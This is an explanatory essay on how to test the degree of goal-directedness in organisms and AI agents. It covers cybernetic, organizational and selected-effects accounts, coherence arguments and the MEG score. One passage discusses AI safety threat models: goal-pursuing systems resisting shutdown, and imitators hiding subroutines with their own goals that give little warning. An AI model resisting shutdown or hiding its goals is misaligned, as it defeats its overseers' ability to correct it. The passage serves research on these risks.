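# Behavioral tests for degrees of goal-directedness drawn from theories of biological teleology

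## What these tests try to measure

Much of what organisms do looks directed at a result. Salmon swim back to the stream where they hatched, bacteria move toward food, and a person who overheats sweats until the body cools. Since the 1940s, biologists and philosophers have tried to define this directedness without appealing to a mind or supposing that a future state causes the behavior that leads to it. Their theories bear on the practical question of how to tell, from behavior alone, to what degree a system is pursuing something and what it is pursuing. If a theory ties pursuit to some pattern in behavior, an observer can look for that pattern, for instance by pushing the system off course to see whether it returns.

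People who evaluate AI systems face the same question. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that evaluations of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions in an environment) mostly score the outcome and neglect the behavior that led to it. They want evaluators to study agents as scientists study other behaving systems, by observing them, disturbing them and interpreting their responses.

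### Terms

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or a behavior by the end it serves, as when someone says the dog is scratching at the door to get out. Philosophers also use the word for the property of being directed at an end, and Tugby, in *Teleology*, takes the subject to cover functions, ends and goals in nature. Goal-directedness is narrower, and means the extent to which a system's behavior works to bring about or keep some state. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a student who stops on the way to class to greet a friend and then continues to the lecture hall.

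A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A commuter who takes the bus on 90% of mornings and the train on the rest has a policy with π(bus | morning) = 0.9. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. For a commuter who cares only about time, the utility could be the negative of the trip's length in minutes, so a 30-minute trip gets −30 and a 40-minute trip gets −40.

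An imitator is a system whose policy reproduces the action frequencies of some demonstrator. A new neighbor who copies the commuter without asking why will also take the bus nine times in ten. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define both parties in this way, as policies that pick actions given what has happened so far. A maximizer selects the action it expects to yield the most of some quantity. With a utility function U, that is the action *a* for which the sum

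Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

over all possible outcomes is largest. If the bus takes 30 minutes and the train 40, a neighbor who maximizes takes the bus every morning. The copying neighbor averages 31 minutes and the maximizing one 30, and a week of watching might not tell them apart.

### Three accounts of purpose

Cybernetic accounts, also called system-property accounts, find goal-directedness in the way a system corrects or compensates for disturbances. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended such a view in the 1970s, gave the example of human blood, whose water content stays near 90 percent because changes in one part of the body set off compensating changes in others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, identifies two properties in Nagel's account: persistence, the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency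 to reach the goal from many starting points. Both concern what a system would do if conditions were different. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, sees reason to think that the theory needs statements about what a system would do in such cases, but finds it hard to formulate them without circularity or counterexamples. Because an undisturbed system gives only weak evidence of goal-directedness, a tester has to disturb, or perturb, the system.

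Organizational accounts hold that a living system's goal is to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. A heart's contractions circulate blood, which keeps the organism alive, including the heart. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, hold that such a loop gives an organism a goal of its own, provided that the organism's parts constrain and maintain one another in a network (closure of constraints). A knife's purpose, by contrast, comes from its designer or user, and cutting does nothing to keep the knife in existence. The corresponding test is to check whether a system's activity helps produce the conditions it depends on, and what happens to the system when the activity stops. Mossio and Bich think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology achieves closure. If they are right, even a very capable chess program has no goal of its own.

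The mainstream view among biologists is that purpose comes from natural selection. On this selected-effects account, a trait's function is whichever of its past effects explains why it spread or survived in a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), revised in 2026, gives the example of feathers, which may have spread at first because they helped in mating displays, later because they helped to regulate body temperature, and later still because they made good flight surfaces. A trait's function therefore depends on its history, and present behavior is at best a clue to that history. Two animals that responded alike in every experiment could have traits with different functions if selection had favored those traits for different reasons.

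A behavior's goal can differ from its function, as in freshwater plankton, which change depth over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that an experimenter with artificial lights can establish that the goal of this movement is steady light, but he thought its function was a steady oxygen supply. Okasha corrects the biology, suggesting that the benefit is more likely something like escape from predators. Moving the lights shows what the plankton respond to, but not which benefit to their ancestors explains the response, so the selected-effects account yields no direct behavioral test.

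### Watching a system and opening it up

A behavioral test changes a system's situation and records how it responds, while inspection of mechanism looks inside the system for parts that store a goal or compare actions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay from AI safety research, treats these as two ways to establish that a system is goal-directed. A system is behaviorally goal-directed if assuming it has a goal predicts its actions better than rival explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed if its insides divide into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. A program that solves mazes might run a systematic search or rely on good rules of thumb, and its recorded behavior could look the same either way. One reader replied to the essay that two such programs would still behave differently in some untested mazes, which a good behavioral test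 is designed to find.

Behavior that looks planned can come from a simple rule. Hunting *Portia* spiders seem to scan the terrain beforehand, as if planning a route, and they detour around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. Okasha recounts experiments showing that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision.

Okasha thinks that a system's behavior is generally compatible with many different goals. A salmon may be swimming toward a stream that has dried up, in which case no record of where it ends up will show where it was going. He argues that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior. Nagel had rejected a similar earlier theory, in which an inner program directs the behavior, mainly because observers cannot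 see the program. Okasha replies that Nagel confused what makes something goal-directed with how anyone can tell that it is. The reply seems right, but behavioral tests are still useful. Even if goal-directedness consists in an inner state, behavior can be good evidence of that state, as a fever is good evidence of an infection.

Inspecting a system's internals is also difficult, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The result is narrow because it covers raw weights and two artificial tasks, and researchers who read a network's activity while it works have had more success.

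In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grids to a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to reconstruct the map the model was working from. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. A purely behavioral score would count all the wrong moves as lapses, though many look like competent pursuit of the goal on an inaccurate map. The evidence is only correlational. When the researchers altered the activity at the positions the probes read, one layer at a time, the model's choice of moves did not change.

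### Degrees and verdicts

Twentieth-century philosophers mostly wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness that would include a salmon and exclude a falling stone. Lee and McShea observe that these philosophers reached no consensus. They instead put persistence and plasticity on continuous scales and set no cut-off above which a system counts as goal-directed, so a high score does not settle whether a system is goal-directed at all. Their measurements suggest that the two properties are partly independent, so a system can score high on one and lower on the other. A system's scores can also change with its surroundings.

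Some evaluators of AI agents now grade in a similar way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts an AI system's purpose into levels. The entry for level 0 reads "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." This describes a mechanism, but the protocol tests behavior by checking whether the goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect the system. A system could therefore get a low grade because it fails to hold on to a goal that it does represent.

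Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any score for goal-directedness measures an objective property of a system. They hold that it measures how well a formal model fits the system, and they point out that one can always specify a goal more finely. A player who wants to win a tennis match and a player who wants to win it within an hour may hit the same shots. This objection is strong against a bare claim that a system is 80 percent goal-directed, but much weaker against a claim that the system returned to a named state after a named disturbance more often than it would by chance. Careful researchers can limit themselves to claims of the second kind.

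### Seven recurring systems

The same few systems serve as test cases for every account.

- A ball in a bowl is a hard case, because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever one releases it and yet few people would call the bottom its goal.
- A thermostat is an easy case for cybernetic accounts, because anyone can read its goal off the dial and open a window to disturb it.
- A bacterium swimming toward food is easy for cybernetic and organizational accounts alike, because it makes up for the currents that deflect it and the food helps to keep it alive.
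- A lookup table, which holds a stored response for every situation, is hard, because with enough entries it can match the behavior of a system that works out results.
- A system trained to copy demonstrations is hard, because the demonstrators usually have goals and a faithful copy of them looks goal-directed too.
- A planner, which works out where each available action leads and takes the best one, is easy as long as it is competent and the tester knows its goal.
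- A language-model agent, which is a language model that acts through a series of moves or commands, is the hardest, because its training mixes copying with the pursuit of reward and its failures may show a lack of skill where the goal is present.

### Copying and pursuing in unfamiliar situations

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One works through the rules and the consequences of each move, and the other looks its moves up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. On this view, calling a program goal-directed means predicting how it will behave in new situations.

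The two neighbors on their way to work part company for the same reason. Suppose that roadworks double the bus ride to 60 minutes. The maximizer switches to the train and arrives in 40. The imitator, if it has only ever seen ordinary mornings and carries its frequencies over, averages 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 minutes. A difference of one minute has become a difference of eighteen. (An imitator that had watched the commuter deal with roadworks might do as well as the maximizer, which is part of what makes imitators difficult to identify.)

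For an advanced AI system, the unfamiliar situation might be one in which people try to switch it off. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced systems trained to imitate humans should be expected to behave differently. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation. They reject six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that uses the imitator's behavior to pursue its own goals. If they are wrong about the subroutine, the system could still imitate humans well in familiar situations, so its behavior there would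 give little warning.

Many deployed systems are neither pure imitators nor pure maximizers. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to earn reward, under a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base policy. Training of this kind seeks the policy π with the highest value of

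expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where KL measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those of the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Take the copying neighbor as the base policy and minus the minutes of travel as the reward. On the morning of the roadworks, the best policy takes the bus 88 percent of the time if β is 100, 55 percent if β is 10, and practically never if β is 1. Between those values the neighbor passes from copying to pursuing with no point on the way at which one stops and the other begins.

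## The cybernetic accounts and their counterexamples

An observer who wants to place a system on the scale from copying to pursuing has to decide what to look for in its behavior. Cybernetic writers gave several answers between 1943 and 1977, each of which a tester can use as a criterion. Each criterion gives a wrong or doubtful result for some familiar system, and nearly all of them do so for a ball in a bowl.

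### Negative feedback

The earliest account came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the difference between the present state of affairs and a goal.

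In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behavior in stages. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation with something else in space or time. A clock's behavior is not purposeful, because its movement is not directed to any final condition. Purposeful behavior is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's behavior according to how far it is from the goal, as in a target-seeking torpedo.

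The resulting test is to move the goal, or interfere with the signals from it, and record whether the path changes. The result can depend on timing. A snake's strike at a frog is so fast that a nerve signal could hardly travel from eye to muscle before the strike ends. Moving the frog beforehand changes where the snake aims, but moving it during the strike does not change the strike's path. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful but without feedback, although they also suggest that all purposeful behavior needs some signal from the goal at some time.

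Feedback can also make a system miss its goal by overcorrecting. Suppose a machine is 1 meter to one side of a light, and each correction moves it back by a fixed multiple of its error. With a multiple of 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.5 meters and then 0.25. With a multiple of 2.5, the machine ends up 1.5 meters away on the other side, then 2.25 meters away on the first side, then about 3.4 on the other. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such a machine and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. A tester who recorded only the distance from the light would conclude that the machine was avoiding it. Recording the direction of each correction would prevent this mistake, since the machine turns toward the light every time.

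In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to most of the definitions. He pointed out that, under the definition of behavior, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also took "correlation" in its ordinary loose sense, meaning any mutual relation. The definition that uses the word then excludes very little. For example, a firework that bursts above a field ends up in a definite relation to the field. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

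In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They thought an observer would analyze the car's behavior the same way whether a person or a mechanism steered it. A designer's intentions don't determine whether a machine's behavior is purposeful either, because a weapon might hunt down people its designer never meant to harm. They were also willing to count simple things as purposeful, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Taylor replied with his own definition, in which purposeful behavior requires a desire for something and a belief that the behavior will bring it about.

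The car example supports the behavioral method, but it works because the man can swerve. Each time the car follows a swerve, an observer can rule out other places it might have been heading. Taylor was right that an observer can learn almost nothing about the goal from a single final condition without any swerving.

### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology*, also published in 1950, the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a match between what a system does and what its surroundings require. His term for this is directive correlation, and it involves four things:

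- C, a variable at some earlier time
- R, the system's response
- E, a condition in the environment at the time of the response
- G, a later outcome

The response is directively correlated with the condition if, over some range of values of C, any change in C changes both R and E, and G follows if and only if R and E match. Tugby notes that the definition is counterfactual, so it covers values C could have taken as well as the one it did.

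A heating controller with a sensor on the outside wall is a simple case. At six in the evening it reads the outside temperature (C) and sets the furnace for the night (R). The same temperature, if it holds, determines how fast the house loses heat (E). The outcome (G) is a room at 20 °C. If the house loses 0.2 kilowatts for each degree of difference between inside and outside, the room settles at

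room temperature = outside temperature + heat supplied ÷ 0.2.

The controller supplies 2 kilowatts when it is 10 °C outside, 4 when it is 0 °C and 5 when it is −5 °C. The room temperatures for all combinations of these power settings and outside temperatures are as follows.

| Outside | 2 kW | 4 kW | 5 kW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 35 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
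| −5 °C | 5 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |

Only three of the nine combinations produce the outcome, and the controller always picks one of the three. A controller that chose settings at random would succeed a third of the time, which is the chance baseline. The tester also has to override the furnace to produce the other six combinations, to check that the room wouldn't have stayed at 20 °C whatever the controller did. If the furnace can supply at most 5 kilowatts, the correlation can hold only down to −5 °C. Sommerhoff treated the width of such a range as a matter of degree.

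Unlike the torpedo, this controller gets no signal from its goal, because it never measures the room's temperature. It might contain only a lookup table with three entries. If the owner insulates the house so that it loses only 0.16 kilowatts per degree, the controller still supplies 4 kilowatts on a night at 0 °C, and the room settles at 25 °C. An ordinary room thermostat would cut the supply to 3.2 kilowatts. So a system can pass Sommerhoff's test using only stored responses. To detect this, a tester has to change something that the earlier variable carries no information about, such as the insulation.

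### Ranges of circumstances and independent parts

R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher of science, kept the idea of a range without the matching. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953) he called behavior plastic if it reaches the goal under a variety of circumstances, and he called the set of those circumstances its "variancy". To test for plasticity, the tester lists circumstances, runs the system in each and records where it reaches the goal.

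The criterion is easy to apply but favors the wrong goals. An animal dies in every set of circumstances, so death has a wider variancy than food or shelter. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides up the circumstances, since a strong current can count as one circumstance or as ten slightly different ones. Comparing the score with an inert object's score in the same places partly solves these problems, but a wide range of successes is not enough by itself to show goal-directedness.

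In his system-property account (1961, revised 1977), Ernest Nagel also asked how the parts of a system bring the result about. The tester names a state G and lists the parts of the system that affect it. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if nothing else changed. The system is directively organized if the other parts then change to keep it in G or bring it back. In Nagel's example of the water content of blood, two parts do the compensating: the muscles add water to the bloodstream and the kidneys take it out. Both change their rates when a person drinks a lot. The wider the range of changes for which the parts can compensate, the more directively organized the system is.

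A proper test on these lines needs two trials for each disturbance, one with the other parts free to respond and one with them held fixed. If the blood returned to 90 percent even with the kidneys and muscles held fixed, they would not be what was compensating.

On its own, this would count the ball as goal-directed, because the force that pushes it back changes whenever its position does. Nagel therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum seems to fail this requirement. If someone pulls a 1-kilogram bob 10 degrees to one side, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons, and at 20 degrees the force is about 3.4. The bob cannot be at 20 degrees while gravity pulls it back with only 1.7 newtons. By contrast,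 no law of nature ties a given water content of the blood to a given rate of work by the kidneys.

### Whether independence excludes the ball

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries six ways of making such a condition precise and finds that each admits some pendulum or excludes some system that clearly has a goal. If the condition is only that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the air temperature changes the length of the band and gravity does not determine the air temperature. If the condition is that two independent forces restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets it, because gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and the muscles each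 respond to the water in the blood and not to one another.

Nagel's remarks about the pendulum suggest a different reading, on which the force that disturbs the system must be independent of the force that restores it. Andrew Woodfield objected that these forces are never independent in a working goal-directed system, because the restoring force balances the disturbing one. Nagel replied in 1977 that they need to be independent only when the system's own balancing is set aside. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that reduces an engine's steam supply when the engine runs too fast. Once the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

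Bedau answers that one can break the bowl too, and then the restoring force no longer balances pushes on the marble. Nagel could say that the comparison is unfair, since an unhitched governor still has arms to measure, while a broken bowl has no restoring force left. But bending the bowl without breaking it would change the slope 3 centimeters from the center, and so the force on a marble there. The link between position and force depends on the shape of the bowl, much as the link between speed and steam depends on how the governor is attached. I see no principled reason to count one link as a law of nature and the other as a feature of the system, so Nagel's requirement does not exclude the marble.

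Adding complexity does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber band. The causal route from disturbance to correction is long and indirect, but nobody would say that the pendulum has acquired a goal.

The 1943 distinction between active and passive behavior does better with simple cases, because a ball in a bowl uses no energy of its own. But it wrongly excludes some goal-directed behavior, such as a hawk soaring on rising air while it looks for rabbits, because Rosenblueth and colleagues class soaring as passive.

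Bedau concludes that what the ball lacks is value. Its return to the bottom does nobody any good. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's movements would benefit the animal and would belong to a goal-directed system, though the physics had not changed. If this is right, pushing the marble around could never reveal the difference, and the tester would have to find out who or what gains from its behavior. (Organizational accounts try to do this without a separate notion of value.)

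The alternative is to accept the ball as goal-directed to a low degree. Nagel resisted this because the term would then apply to almost every process and distinguish nothing. Yet in a passage that *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes, he calls it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis, and recalls that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Okasha makes a related criticism of the whole debate, which is that its participants assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their theories against those judgments.

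If goal-directedness comes in degrees, giving the ball a low grade seems the better choice. The tester must then report the range of disturbances as well as the success rate, because the ball's success depends on that range. It returns every time it is displaced within the bowl, a higher success rate than most torpedoes would have, but it never returns once it is pushed over the rim.

### Missing and impossible goals

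The accounts also exclude some behavior that is goal-directed. Lee and McShea recount Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people look for things that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone. Because the stone does not exist, no signal from it can correct the search. Scheffler also described a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. Since no mouse appears, the cat's behavior fits many other goals as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse.

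Tugby collects counterexamples to an obvious repair, which is to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse if it would have chased one that came out. Suppose the cat's owner would have produced some salmon at the very moment the mouse appeared. The cat would have gone for the salmon, although it had been waiting for a mouse. If a bowl of cream had appeared instead, the cat would have gone for that too, although it was not waiting for cream. One can add the condition that nothing gets in the way, but then someone has to specify what counts as getting in the way. A complete list could be endless, and without one the claim is only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

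I think these cases are a smaller problem for a test than for a definition. A tester can list a few distractions in advance and exclude the trials in which they occur, so the salmon would rule out only one trial. The cream case is harder to handle, because no number of chases will show which food the cat had in mind while it crouched. The tester needs a trial in which the two goals call for different behavior during the wait. If someone blocks the mousehole in full view of the cat, only a cat that is waiting for a mouse has a reason to leave.

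Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that an inner representation fixes a system's goal. This idea, which is close to Okasha's, handles the counterexample of the philosopher's stone. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have such representations.

Douglas Ehring raised the problem of impossible goals in 1984. On Nagel's account, a system has a goal only if it can find some combination of its variables that achieves it, and no such combination exists for an impossible goal. A person might spend years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, changing methods after each failure, yet Nagel's account implies that the person does not have that goal.

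Sometimes a tester can get around this by making the goal reachable. On a night at −15 °C, a room thermostat set to 20 °C in the uninsulated house runs the furnace at its full 5 kilowatts, but the room settles at 10 °C, which an observer might take for the goal. If the tester adds a portable heater that supplies 3 kilowatts, the furnace drops to 4 kilowatts and the room settles at 20 °C, although it would reach 25 °C with both at full power. The tester can then infer that the goal is 20 °C, which the system could not reach by itself. The tester cannot make squaring the circle possible, so in that case they can record only the kind of changes the person makes after each failure.

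Ehring also described a bird of prey that systematically misses, so that it usually wounds its target and rarely kills it. A tester who only counted outcomes might infer that wounding is the bird's goal. Recording what the bird does next would be a better test, because a bird that strikes wounded prey again is behaving as if wounding was not enough.

### Programs inside and fields outside

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback makes goal-directed processes more precise but is not what makes them goal-directed. As Okasha describes his view, a goal-directed process has an endpoint at which it stops, and an evolved program that encodes instructions for getting there. The program is mainly genetic, though in many animals learning can modify it. Since the program exists before the behavior starts, the future doesn't have to cause the present, and a process can be goal-directed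 even if its goal is missing. Mayr excluded the ball because natural law alone governs its movement.

Nagel replied that an inner program produces the knee reflex, which does not seem goal-directed. He also argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes without excluding the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Rosenblueth and colleagues had used the clock as an example of something without a purpose. This supports Okasha's doubt about the data, because the theorists disagree about the cases they use to check their theories. Mayr's account also gives a behavioral tester only one thing to look for, whether the process stops at its endpoint, and a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl does that too.

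In the biologist Daniel McShea's theory, which Lee and McShea summarize, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger external field that directs it. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient spreading from the food. For someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. The field guides the entity back when it strays, and because the field is extensive, the entity can find its way from many starting points.

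This suggests a test that the other accounts do not, in which the tester separates the field from the goal object. If a tester plays the sound of a ship's engines from an empty stretch of sea, a torpedo that homes on sound will turn toward it. McShea can easily explain missing goals of this kind, since the field can exist without the ship. The search for the philosopher's stone is harder to explain, because it is unclear what external field guides it.

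The theory easily applies to the ball, with the bowl as the field. It also offers a way to tell the ball from the bacterium, which is to leave the field as it is and replace the entity with something inert. A glass bead, a pea and a steel ball all end up at the bottom of the bowl, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the bowl. A bead in the bacterium's dish drifts at random, while the bacterium climbs the gradient. But a compass needle also passes this test, because a wooden needle in its place does not turn north.

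### What to vary and what to record

Each account requires the tester to name a candidate goal first. After that they call for different experiments.

| Account | What to vary | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative feedback | The position of the goal, or the signals from it, before and during the movement | The direction and delay of each correction |
| Sommerhoff | The earlier variable, and then the response alone, by overriding it | Which pairs of response and condition produce the outcome |
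| Braithwaite | The circumstances, from a list drawn up in advance | The circumstances in which the system reaches the goal |
| Nagel | One part or outside condition at a time, with the other parts free and then held fixed | Which parts change, and whether the goal state returns |
| Mayr | The starting distance from the supposed endpoint | Where the process stops |
| McShea | The field apart from the goal object, and the entity within the field | Whether the path follows the field, and whether an inert substitute takes the same path |

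The same tests apply to software, such as an AI agent asked to book the cheapest flight on a given day. A tester interested in feedback would change the fares while the agent was comparing them and see whether it changed its choice. On Sommerhoff's account, the tester would also force some bookings that the agent had not chosen, to check that its choices affected the price. On Nagel's, the tester would raise the fare on the usual airline twice, once with the agent's search tool working and once with it disabled. If the agent found the cheapest flight both times, something other than the search compensated for the change, perhaps a stored list of airlines.

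## Stating the goal and scoring how well it predicts behavior

A tester who changes the fares while an agent compares flights is assuming that the agent is looking for a cheap one. This assumption is the goal hypothesis. The tester has to state it before the trials begin, because after seeing the behavior, a tester can always find a goal that fits it perfectly.

### Why the goal has to come first

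Coherence arguments in decision theory hold that anyone whose choices do not maximize expected utility is following an inferior strategy, because some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some AI safety researchers took this to show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that any behavior whatever maximizes some utility function. One can always write

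U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise,

where *h* is everything that has happened so far. In Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the example is a creature that twitches on the ground. Under this function it gets full marks for every twitch. So does a ball that rolls down the side of a bowl.

Suppose someone takes the train to work on Wednesday and the bus on the other four weekdays. A function that gives one point for each of those choices scores the week five out of five. But there are 32 ways to fill five days with bus and train trips, and each gets a perfect score from its own function. A tester who began the week with equal confidence in all 32 functions would have given every possible week a probability of 1/32, the same as if the traveler were tossing a coin. A tester who wrote down "the shortest trip"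 as the goal on Sunday, knowing that the bus was faster, would have predicted five bus rides, which could have turned out wrong and did on Wednesday.

Grace describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. If its hypothesized goal was a good membership at a low price, the program has wasted a dollar a week. But one could say afterward that it wanted that exact sequence of deals, or that it enjoys agreeing to things.

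One reply to Shah is to limit what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assigns utility only to the final state. Its argument needs that limit, because if earlier steps could also be rewarded, any policy would be optimal for some utility function. Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out, and that coherence depends on a system's internal preferences as well as its actions. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other stuck in an argument about where to go. The cars look the same from outside, but the arguing couple will probably drive off once the argument is over.

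A behavioral tester cannot look inside the car, so the tester should follow the first reply and name the outcomes that matter in the goal hypothesis, leaving out the system's own actions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

After stating a goal, the tester measures how well it predicts the system's behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. Under MEG, a decision is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming the system optimizes that function.

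Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes one way or the other. To compute the score, a tester takes these steps:

1. Name the decision (left or right), what the mouse knows when it decides (the side the cheese is on), and the outcome that carries utility (+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
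2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Choose the one of these policies that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, and subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

Randomness (entropy) comes into the second step because the tester wants to assume as little as possible about the mouse beyond its level of success. Including every level of success means that a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese. For a single decision, the policies in question all have the form

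π_β(*a* | *s*) = e^(β × U(*a*, *s*)) ÷ Σ e^(β × U(*a*′, *s*)),

where *s* is the situation, the sum runs over all available actions *a*′, and β measures how strongly utility governs the choice. At β = 0 the policy is random. As β grows, it approaches always taking the best action, and with a negative β it favors the worst. The score is then

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

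where *n* is the number of actions and the average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, the terms add up. Because the logarithms are natural ones, the unit is the nat.

Take a mouse that turns toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy also turns toward it 90 percent of the time, which requires e^(2β) = 9, so β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is

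0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.

A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the difference is 0.37 nats. A mouse that always turned toward the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that turns toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, which scores 0.19.

The score rises slowly at first and then steeply as accuracy increases. A mouse that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.02, and one that is right 99 percent of the time scores 0.64. The score also measures the strength of the evidence for the cheese hypothesis over random choice. At 0.37 nats per decision, ten decisions give 3.7 nats on average, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favor of the cheese hypothesis.

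Comparing the goal hypothesis with random choice is a weak test, however. The neighbor who copies a commuter takes the bus on nine mornings in ten. If the goal hypothesis is a short trip, this neighbor also scores 0.37 on ordinary mornings, while the neighbor who maximizes scores 0.69. The copier scores lower only because the commuter was inconsistent. If the commuter had taken the bus every day, a perfect copy would have scored 0.69 too.

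On mornings when roadworks make the bus slower than the train, the copying neighbor still takes the bus nine times in ten and still scores 0.37, because MEG is as high for reliably doing badly as for reliably doing well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice. The copier would then score −0.37 on those mornings and the maximizer 0.69. So MEG can distinguish the two neighbors, but only with a signed score and an unfamiliar situation.

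### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. If the tester fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it, doubling the utilities from ±1 to ±2 would raise the average log probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior was the same.

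They also prove that the score is zero for uniformly random behavior and cannot exceed the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one. The maximum is 13.9 nats for a task with twenty two-way decisions and 0.69 nats for a task with one, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

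A system that cannot affect the outcome always scores zero. If a mouse runs left and right while a timer drops the cheese, its movements are no evidence that it wants the cheese, however well they happen to match that goal.

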